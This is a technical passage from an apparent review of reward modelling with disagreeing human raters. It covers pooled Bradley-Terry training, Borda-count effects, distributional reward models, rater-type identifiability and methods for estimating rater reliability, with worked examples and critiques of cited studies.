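Training on the full score made recommendations more alike, partly because of the score's average part. This is probably because training combines updates from all users. The average part pushes the model towards the same products for everyone, while the user-specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel. Subtracting the average had little effect on accuracy. For beauty products, the share of users whose next purchase was among the top ten recommendations fell from 8.4 to 8.1 per cent, and for sports products it rose slightly.

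The scoring model did distinguish between users. When it ranked the beauty products directly, the next purchase was in its top ten for 7.0 per cent of users, compared with 1.3 per cent when everyone received the same ranking by average score. User-specific information therefore mattered far more for products than for the chatbot responses in PRISM and Community Alignment. This makes sense because a shopper's history is the only clue to what they need next, while a chatbot user states the need in the prompt and both responses are attempts to meet it. This difference also limits the lesson for reward models, because the shared part of a chatbot response's score includes correctness and clarity, which no developer would want to subtract.

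### Why the results differ

Rater-specific terms produce large gains mostly where researchers have built large differences into the raters. Simulated raters in P-SOUPS disagree on every pair. The artificial raters of Eldagla and colleagues often have opposite preferences and apply them without error, while real people sometimes contradict themselves. The error in a rater-specific term also depends on the number of comparisons. Each artificial rater supplied 240 pairs after the researchers had discarded those on which the rater was nearly indifferent.

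How researchers build and split the data can create or hide a gain. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts in their artificial data, so the test pairs contained no responses from training. They also gave all artificial raters the same responses to judge. If each rater had judged responses written specially for them, a pooled model could have learned one shared direction for detecting tailored responses, which would have made it look personalised.

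The choice of baseline explains part of the remaining conflict. The factor models in the previous section made small gains on TL;DR with new raters, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition gained nothing from 50 comparisons on Community Alignment. The TL;DR studies compared their models with separately trained pooled models, which may differ from the factor models in other ways besides lacking rater information. The datasets also differ, so the TL;DR gains could still be real.

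### Individual preferences these tests could miss

People may still want different things despite the null results on PRISM and Community Alignment. Kirk and colleagues found a small benefit from personalisation among real users, and He and colleagues found that a rater's own examples help more than someone else's. Both findings are consistent with individual tastes that are real but weak compared with the tastes raters share. By the calculation at the start of this section, a model would need very accurate estimates of these individual tastes to gain even half a point.

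A rater's preferences may also vary by subject, which one direction per rater can't represent. For example, someone may want bluntness about code and tact about grief. Averaged over subjects, these preferences could cancel and leave almost no deviation from the shared direction, even if both are strong and stable. P-GenRM's profiles change with the prompt for this reason. Detecting such a pattern requires analysing each rater's choices within each subject, and PRISM has too few comparisons per person to do that.

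Finally, the responses may not have differed in the ways that mattered to a rater. The PRISM team told its models to keep answers under 50 words, to limit the influence of length and demand less of the raters' attention, so a person who likes long, detailed explanations had little chance to show it.

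## How pooling disagreeing raters produces wrong scores

On the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, giving a reward model information about the rater adds little to its average accuracy. Where raters disagree more sharply, a reward model trained on their pooled judgements can miss the minority's choices and can even give a higher score to a response that raters like less on average.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer concise answers to detailed ones by 2 units, the other 40 per cent prefer detailed answers by 4 units, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

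| | Share of raters | Margin of concise over detailed | Probability of picking concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer concise | 60% | +2 | 0.881 |
| Prefer detailed | 40% | −4 | 0.018 |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 on average | 0.536 |

The last probability is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018. With enough comparisons, the pooled model's loss is lowest when its prediction matches this probability, so its margin converges to ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14 in favour of concise answers. The average of the raters' own margins, however, favours detailed answers by 0.4.

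The pooled model and the average score differ because the logistic function flattens out at large margins. Doubling a margin from 2 to 4 raises the probability of picking the preferred answer only from 0.88 to 0.98, so a strong preference affects the pooled model only slightly more than a moderate one. *The Sign Estimator* likewise criticises standard training for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In this example, the pooled model favours concise answers once more than 56 per cent of raters prefer them, while the average score favours them only above 67 per cent.

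The pooled model's accuracy on this pair is also low, at most 53.6 per cent, which it reaches by always predicting the concise answer. A model given each rater's group can reach 92.1 per cent (0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.982). Barreto and colleagues describe the difference as a game in which the player picks a response either before or after learning who will judge it.

Calling the pooled score wrong assumes that the right score is the average of the raters' scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues defend the average in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). They point out that adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change that group's choices, but can change which response scores highest with its least satisfied raters. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem, and equal weight per person is the natural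 choice. But a Bradley-Terry margin of 4 means only that someone picks the detailed answer 98 times in 100, which they could do even if they barely cared about the difference.

### From a near-tie to a general preference

This small preference reaches responses that nobody has judged through updates to the model's weights. At a margin of zero, every comparison moves the weights equally far, but raters pick the concise answer slightly more often, so the weights drift towards concision. As the margin grows, picks of the detailed answer become less expected and move the weights further. The drift stops at a margin of 0.14, where these larger updates balance the more frequent picks of the concise answer.

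Let $d$ be the concise answer's representation minus the detailed one's. If the weights start at zero and every training pair differs by $d$, a new pair with difference $d_{\text{new}}$ gets the margin

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.14 \cdot \frac{d_{\text{new}}^\top d}{d^\top d}.$$

Two answers to a tax question that differ in the same way also get a margin of 0.14, and two that differ by twice as much get 0.29. The model gives these margins even if all raters would want a detailed answer about tax, unless it has learned from other comparisons to treat tax questions differently.

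Reinforcement learning amplifies the preference. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely at first, the pooled score makes the concise answer about four times as likely as the detailed one. The average score would make the detailed answer 55 times as likely as the concise one. Without a penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the optimal model always gives the top-scoring response. Two-fifths of the raters would then always get the answer they like less.

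### Average win rates

With more than two responses, the pooled score also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions the rater received are another. They proved that pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For a response $a$ in a set $A$, this is its average chance of winning:

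$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b).$$

The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

A response with a higher score has a higher total on the left, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score. The ranking stays the same if training also penalises the squares of the scores.

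The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set, and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are trained on only a few pairs per prompt and use the same parameters for every response. With a linear head, the loss is lowest when predicted and actual choices balance for each entry of the representation, rather than for each response. Pooled training therefore tends towards the Borda ranking, but a real model's ranking can differ from it.

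In work on direct preference optimisation, Shirali and colleagues extended the result to pairs that are not sampled uniformly. Each win then counts in proportion to how often the losing response appears in the data. In their example, two equally common types of rater score three responses.

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

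The average favours response 2. Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2 per cent of direct comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does (57.5 per cent compared with 52.0). If response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the responses in the data and the other two share the rest equally, the pooled model ranks response 2 first. At 4 per cent, it ranks response 1 first, although the raters' preferences are the same. Such a small change can reverse the ranking because responses 1 and 2 are almost tied, but even unlimited data would not prevent the reversal.

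Pooling can also favour a response that few raters strongly prefer. In another example from the same paper, one type of rater strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average score but win slightly more than half of their comparisons with each alternative, so the pooled model ranks them first.

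Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average score. A moderate change in how often each alternative appears also changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question, though they report similar discrepancies in other surveys. They had to infer each group's scores from the answers people gave, because nobody compared the answers in pairs.

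Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling does not harm the ranking if raters' deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for each one, apart from some unusual distributions. The Borda count and the average then rank responses in the same order, and deviations in the margin between two responses are symmetric. In the concise and detailed example, these deviations are asymmetric, at +2.4 for 60 per cent of raters and −3.6 for the rest. Even if the majority agrees with the average on every pair, the Borda count can still reverse the order of two responses because it also counts how each compares with other responses.

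Borda voting also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly. A rater who wants one response to win can pick poor responses over its main rival, which lowers the rival's win rate.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

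$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. A large spread is meant to mark responses whose scores depend on something the model can't see.

One pair cannot determine the spread. In the concise and detailed example, any difference in means equal to 0.09 times the combined standard deviation gives the observed 53.6 per cent. Estimating the spread requires comparisons of the same or similar responses with other alternatives.

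The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public data. Raters had judged which response was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half, but the reward models' input did not include which instruction applied. The researchers used the predicted distributions to calculate how much of the variation in scores the text explained. For the mean-and-variance version, this was 89 per cent when they trained on the helpfulness half alone, 77 per cent on the harmlessness half alone, and 53 per cent on both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two instructions.

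They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. Every model was trained on both halves of the data.

| Reward model | Ranking by | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
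| Mean and variance | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | low end of range | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels | low end of range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not reduce the jailbreak rate until the researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1 per cent of the predicted range. That rule suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, where caution is a sensible default. With differences of taste, it would again favour the medium-length summary, which nobody loves or scores very low. A distribution also can't replace a rater-specific model, because it shows that scores vary but not which raters would give the high ones.

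### "Diverging Preferences" and contested pairs

In theory, a pooled model should give contested pairs small margins, as it does in the concise and detailed example. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that real reward models often did not. The study used the datasets MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference.

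The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was the most common reason, at 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses contributed to the disagreement in 14 and 24 per cent, respectively. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately about which applied. Still, most disagreements seemed to come from taste or an ambiguous request rather than mistakes by raters.

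They then trained reward models built on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They report that the models gave contested pairs margins similar to those of pairs on which raters agreed, even when training used every rater's judgement. The margins still differed somewhat. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed which was better, 0.86 when most saw a tie, and 1.22, about midway between, when raters disagreed.

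Developers often replace several raters' judgements with the majority's choice, which makes the model more confident. If five random raters judge the concise and detailed answers, the majority picks the concise one 57 per cent of the time, and the pooled margin rises from 0.14 to 0.27. In the MultiPref experiment, training on every judgement instead of the majority's choice lowered the average probability for pairs the raters agreed on from 0.79 to 0.67. The model became less confident in general but did not learn which pairs were contested.

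The researchers' measure of decisiveness also exaggerates it somewhat. They averaged the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is never below 0.5, so random errors in the scores raise the average even for true ties. This may partly explain why a leading Skywork reward model averaged 0.76 on pairs that most raters had called ties.

Their remedy was also a distributional reward model, trained on every rater's judgement. Its AUC for telling contested pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

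These results describe reward models from 2024, and later papers have relied on the conclusion without repeating the measurement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, cites that conclusion as a reason not to interpret the scale it fits to each comparison as a measure of rater error. Lee and colleagues' calibration test on PRISM is more recent evidence that a pooled model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated. But no two PRISM raters judged the same pair, so the test can't show whether the errors are concentrated where people disagree. We don't yet know whether current reward models still score contested pairs as if raters agreed on them.

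### Identifying types of rater from their choices

Anonymous comparisons of a single pair of answers are not enough to identify the groups of raters. If everyone preferred the concise answer by 0.14, the data would look the same as with the 60–40 split, but the average would favour the concise answer in the first case and the detailed answer in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average scores from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

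*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much an anonymous choice between two options leaves undetermined. If the two picks are coded as +1 and −1, the variance between raters' expected choices measures lasting disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. In the concise and detailed example, this variance is 0.71, but a pooled probability of 0.536 is compatible with any value from 0 to 0.995. An even split could mean that everyone chooses at random, that two halves of the group have firm and opposite tastes, or that nobody sees a difference and the interface forces a choice. Asking the same people again and allowing them to abstain would distinguish these cases. The researchers tested this only on synthetic data built to match their theory.

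Data on many pairs contain more information, because each type's choices must follow from a single set of scores. Suppose there are two types and $n$ responses. The unknowns are $n-1$ score differences for each type and the share of raters in one type, $2n-1$ in total. The data provide $n(n-1)/2$ choice probabilities, so four responses give six probabilities for seven unknowns, and five give ten for nine. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is identifiable, except for a negligible set of special cases. Estimating the probabilities precisely enough would still take many judgements of the same responses, unless the model can combine evidence from different prompts through their representations.

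This result qualifies a claim that is often stated more strongly. Raheja and Pochhi state that pairwise comparisons can't identify rater types and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. They give no proof and credit the result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises that paper more cautiously, saying that comparisons can be insufficient without additional structure.

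*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), by Zhao, Piech and Xia, contains older proofs of this kind. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. As *MoPLEx* (2026) restates their result, a mixture of $k$ types is unidentifiable from rankings of $m$ responses when $m \le 2k-1$. A mixture of two types is therefore unidentifiable from rankings of three responses, as well as from comparisons of two. "Unidentifiable" means that some different mixtures produce identical data. This is compatible with the 2022 theorem, which shows that such mixtures are rare exceptions when there are two types.

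*MoPLEx* gives an example in which half the raters rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second, hypothetical population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. For any three of the responses, both populations produce the same rankings in the same proportions, so only rankings of all four can show whether the raters who put A above B also put C above D.

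A ranking helps here because it links several choices by one person, and a rater identifier does the same. If each rater compares A with B and then C with D, those two linked choices are enough to distinguish the populations. The obstacle in this example is anonymity rather than the use of pairs. Shirali and colleagues likewise found that two comparisons from each rater were enough to partly correct the bias in direct preference optimisation. Longer rankings can help when identifiers are missing. In a synthetic test with two to four groups, *MoPLEx* varied ranking length from two responses to eight, and longer rankings allowed a small language model to identify the true groups.

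Response times could help show how strong a preference is. Psychological models of decision-making predict that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, so a quick pick of the detailed answer would suggest a strong preference for it. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) gave a transformer examples of a new person's choices and had it predict that person's other choices. They report that it adapted to the person much better when it also received response times, on both synthetic data and real human decisions.

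They also claim that adapting to a new person from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible. Their proof covers only a transformer with a single layer of simplified attention, which averages the examples and applies one fixed linear map. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's weights from enough choices, provided the pairs differ in every relevant direction. The proof therefore shows a limit of that architecture rather than of the data. Chatbot responses also pose a practical difficulty, because a slow choice may only mean that the answers were long.

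### More raters or more comparisons from each

Pooled or not, a reward model can generalise badly to new people if it has learned from too few. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that separates the number of raters, $N$, from the number of comparisons each one makes, $n$. For a given reward model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between its loss on the training data and its expected loss on the whole population is at most

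$$\frac{1}{3N}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,N\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

They rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. $W$ is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and $B$ is the variance between raters' average losses. More comparisons per rater reduce only the $W$ term, while more raters reduce both. Here is the bound for $W = 0.04$, $B = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, values chosen for illustration:

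| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |

The first three rows each use 10,000 comparisons in total. Once 100 raters have made 100 comparisons each, further comparisons from them barely lower the bound. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a new rater, though Barreto and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible.

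A second version of the bound covers choosing a reward model from a class. It grows with the size of the class, and a class of models that can distinguish between raters is larger than a class that can't. If raters have the same preferences, the larger class offers no better model and may need more data to do equally well. If they disagree, its best model can have a lower loss, which may outweigh the need for more data.

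Taken literally, the advice to collect one comparison per rater would defeat the purpose of a rater-specific model. If each rater's identifier appears only once, it can't link that rater's choices, so the data is effectively anonymous. The bound describes how well a training loss represents the population, not how precisely a model can estimate one person's weights. A dataset for rater-specific models therefore needs many raters with several comparisons each.

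## Telling disagreement between raters from inconsistent or careless judgements

Collecting several comparisons from each rater helps a rater-specific model only if the choices reflect a stable taste. If two raters reliably disagree, a model that takes the rater's identity as input can in principle predict both of them. But no model can predict every choice of a rater who would choose differently on another day, however much data it has about that person.

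Votes on a pair of responses can't distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistent or careless judgements unless the same people judge the pair again. If 80 per cent of a large group of raters pick response A over response B, it may be that 80 per cent of them always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that each rater picks A 80 per cent of the time.

| | Fixed tastes | Inconsistent raters |
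|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for A | 80% | 80% |
| Two different raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| One rater makes the same choice twice | 100% | 68% |
| Best accuracy without knowing the rater | 80% | 80% |
| Best accuracy when the rater is known | 100% | 80% |

### How inconsistency limits held-out accuracy

Take a rater who repeats a choice 75 per cent of the time. Assume that on every pair the rater picks their usual favourite with the same probability $p$, and that the errors in the two judgements are independent. The choices match if the rater picks the favourite both times or the other response both times, so

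$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.75 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.854.$$

A perfect model would always predict the favourite and be right 85.4 per cent of the time. This is higher than the repeat rate because an unusual choice on either occasion can prevent a match, while the model has to predict only one choice.

The ceiling on a model's accuracy is lower if some pairs are harder than others. A rater who is certain about half the pairs and chooses at random on the rest also repeats 75 per cent of their choices on average, but no model can predict more than 75 per cent of them. A 75 per cent repeat rate can therefore mean a ceiling anywhere from 75 to 85.4 per cent, depending on how difficulty varies across pairs.

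If raters remember their first choice and stick to it, their two judgements aren't independent, and the repeat rate and the calculated ceiling will both be too high. Careless raters can also look consistent. Someone who always clicks the response on the left will repeat every choice unless the responses swap sides.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some inconsistency, since a margin of 1.76 gives the probability of 0.854 above. Random mistakes pull that probability towards one half without changing which response the rater picks more often, so they mainly increase the number of comparisons needed. Mistakes that lean in one direction are worse, because if tired raters pick the longer answer without reading either, more of their judgements will only teach the model to reward length more confidently.

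### When raters judge the same responses twice

Few preference datasets contain repeated judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected some while studying whether people prefer chatbot answers that use stored information about them. Participants compared two answers, one of which drew on their personal details, to questions from their own ChatGPT history. They could also rate the two "about the same". Three days later, ten participants judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

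| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a gap in this direction, because wider margins should produce steadier choices. But a 15-point difference between samples this small could easily be due to chance, and ten people may not be typical. Raters could also switch to "about the same", so a mismatch was not necessarily a reversal. Forcing them to pick a side would probably have raised the repeat rates, because some of those near-ties would have matched the original choice.

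After seeing these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8 per cent of them correctly for people outside its training data. If 73.9 per cent were the true repeat rate for a forced choice, the ceiling on accuracy would lie between 74 and 85 per cent. The model might then have little room to improve, but ten raters are too few to show whether that is so.

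PRISM happens to contain cases where a rater scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use these repeats to argue that many judgements express no real preference. They call such judgements "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers from people who have no opinion. They found 44 cases in which the rater's scores were 15 to 90 points apart, with an average gap of 35. One rater gave a standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

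Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate from these 44 cases how common this is. They started with 136 pairs of near-identical items that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart, then kept only those with the same prompt, response and language model. The sample never included repeats with similar scores, so there is no total to divide 44 by.

The reported inconsistency rate was 20 per cent, or 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs. But of the 135 pairs with identical prompts, only 65 had identical responses. The responses differed in the other 70, so the rater may have liked one response better.

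The same problem probably affects the claim that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs. An appendix gives a similar rate, 55 per cent, for 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Most of those pairs could come from the opening prompts, where PRISM raters scored up to four different responses to the same prompt, and a preference dataset is supposed to contain different scores for different responses.

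Even the 44 cases may include some reasonable changes of mind, because the matching criteria don't cover the earlier conversation, and "You're welcome!" can be a good reply in one conversation and irritating in another. Eighteen of the cases concern greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and a rater who scores these inconsistently may still have firm views about medical advice.

### Wording and the 18.6 per cent of harm labels

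Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer prompts. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, but the researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent in meaning. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

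Those two reactor prompts had average scores of 80 and 65, so raters as a group thought the first was worse. Some of the differences between one person's scores may therefore reflect a real difference in how the requests read. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

For their most prominent result, the researchers used a broader measure. They grouped prompts by type of harm, such as privacy, calculated the variance of each rater's scores within each group, and divided it by the variance in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within one type of harm are about as scattered as their scores in general.

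Removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm labels towards permissiveness.

However, this measure doesn't compare repeated judgements. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking will have a high variance within that type of harm, yet might give the same scores a week later. The ratio was also strongly correlated with leniency ($r = -0.65$ with the average harm score). Removing high-ratio raters therefore removes many lenient ones, which would change verdicts even if every rater were consistent.

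In the researchers' simulations, each verdict was the majority view of five randomly chosen raters. Using only low-ratio raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only high-ratio raters changed 11. Some verdicts would have changed whichever raters were kept, because five-person majorities are unstable when opinion is nearly even, so a random half of the raters would have been a useful control. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

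### Estimating scores and reliability together

Without repeated judgements, developers can estimate reliability from how well each rater's choices fit everyone else's. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give every item one score and every rater a reliability $\beta_u$ between −1 and 1:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid u) = \sigma\big(\beta_u\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big).$$

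A rater with reliability $\beta_u = 1$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with $\beta_u = 0$ chooses at random, and one with $\beta_u = -1$ tends to pick the worse item. Both the scores and the reliabilities are unknown at the start, so the algorithm improves its estimates of each in turn.

1. For each comparison $i$, it takes the current margin $d_i$ of the chosen item over the rejected one and computes a weight $\kappa_i = \tanh(\beta_u d_i/2)/(2\beta_u d_i)$. The weight is ¼ when $\beta_u d_i$ is zero and shrinks as the predicted choice becomes more certain.
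2. It updates each rater's reliability to $\beta_u = \sum_i d_i \,/\, \big(2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2\big)$, summing over that rater's comparisons.
3. It solves a set of linear equations for the scores, in which comparisons by raters with reliabilities near zero count for little.

The algorithm alternates between the last two steps until their results settle, then recomputes the weights and starts again. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs whose scores differ by 1 and picks the higher-scoring item seven times. The margins add up to 7 − 3 = 4. With weights of ¼, the reliability is 4/(2 × ¼ × 10) = 0.8. If the scores stay fixed, further rounds bring the reliability to 0.85. $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.70, which is the share of pairs on which the rater agreed with the scores.

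On real data, Shejole and colleagues' method improved only slightly on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Accuracy rose from 79.01 to 79.21 per cent when people judged which of two faces was older, and from 68.04 to 69.59 per cent when they judged which of two passages was harder to read. The organisers of the face dataset had already removed raters who failed on easy pairs, so there was less carelessness left to correct. When the researchers added large numbers of artificial spammers, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while their method held up much better.

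Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, allow for different kinds of error. They give each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities $C_{tk}$ that the rater answers $k$ when the true answer is $t$, where each answer is A, B or a tie. They fit the tables by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the true answers and updating the tables.

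In the expectation step, the probability that pair $i$ has true answer $t$ is

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer and $\pi_t$ is how common the true answer $t$ is overall. Suppose two raters who are right 60 per cent of the time pick A, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time picks B. Ignoring ties and starting from even odds, A gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 and B gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability of B is 0.144/0.180, or 80 per cent, although most raters picked A.

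The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k} \gamma_{it}}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}.$$

If rater $j$ picked B on pairs where A was probably the true answer, the entry for that mistake grows. The method also sets $\pi_t$ to the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all pairs, then returns to the expectation step. At the end, a rater's reliability is their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers. Huang and colleagues drop pairs whose most likely true answer is a tie, and give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree.

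They used the result to train chatbots by direct preference optimisation. With the MultiPref data, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent for a Llama 3 8B model but fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent for a Qwen model. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the judgements listed first for each pair as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. Most results with HelpSteer2 also improved. That improvement probably didn't come from knowing which individuals are reliable, and dropping or down-weighting contested pairs may explain part of it.

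### Consistent minorities

All these methods judge raters against a standard that everyone is supposed to share. The obvious objection is that someone with a stable but unusual taste will look unreliable. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, provide a particularly clear example. They show chatbot users responses from two language models and estimate how attentive each user is from how often they pick the stronger model's response. If an attentive user would pick it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

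$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. If it is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model only 30 per cent of the time gets an attentiveness of zero, the same as someone tossing a coin. The method would discard this user's choices even if they write poetry and the weaker model is better at it. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when the assumption fails.

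| Method | What raters are assumed to share | Treatment of a rater who steadily prefers the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Shejole and colleagues | one score per item | negative reliability, so choices count in reverse |
| Huang and colleagues | one true answer per pair | low reliability, and a vote for B becomes evidence for A |
| Cai and Li | one probability of picking the stronger model | zero attentiveness, so choices are discarded |

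Reversing raters' judgements is more damaging than excluding them. If 60 per cent of raters always prefer concise answers and 40 per cent always prefer detailed ones, the model of Shejole and colleagues fits both groups by giving the majority positive reliabilities and the minority negative ones. It then treats the minority's choices as evidence for concise answers, and gives them more weight the more firmly the minority prefers detail.

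The weighting used by Huang and colleagues can also hide disagreement between raters. On their agreement scale of 0 to 1, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters scores 0.03. If the method gives the three majority raters a reliability of 0.9 and the other two 0.1, the same vote scores 0.64. Huang and colleagues describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary, not the one correct answer, but the calculation treats departures from it as errors.

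The published tests don't show how often raters with unusual tastes are mistaken for unreliable ones. Shejole and colleagues used tasks with known answers, such as which of two faces is older, so a rater who consistently chose the younger face was wrong. Huang and colleagues measured overall win rates, which could improve even if a minority got worse answers. They traced the very low reliabilities in MultiPref mainly to raters with too few judgements for a stable estimate, so unusual tastes don't explain most of those cases. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. That makes it less likely that the ratio singles out one demographic group, but it could still single out people from different backgrounds who share a taste.

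A reliability term is mathematically the same as a latent-factor model with one direction, since each rater's score is a personal weight times a shared score. With two or more directions, the proportions of a rater's weights can represent taste and their overall size can represent consistency, so a rater who consistently holds minority preferences need not be mistaken for a careless one. Taste and consistency are both hard to estimate from few choices, so inconsistency may be one reason why terms for individual raters added nothing on PRISM and Community Alignment.

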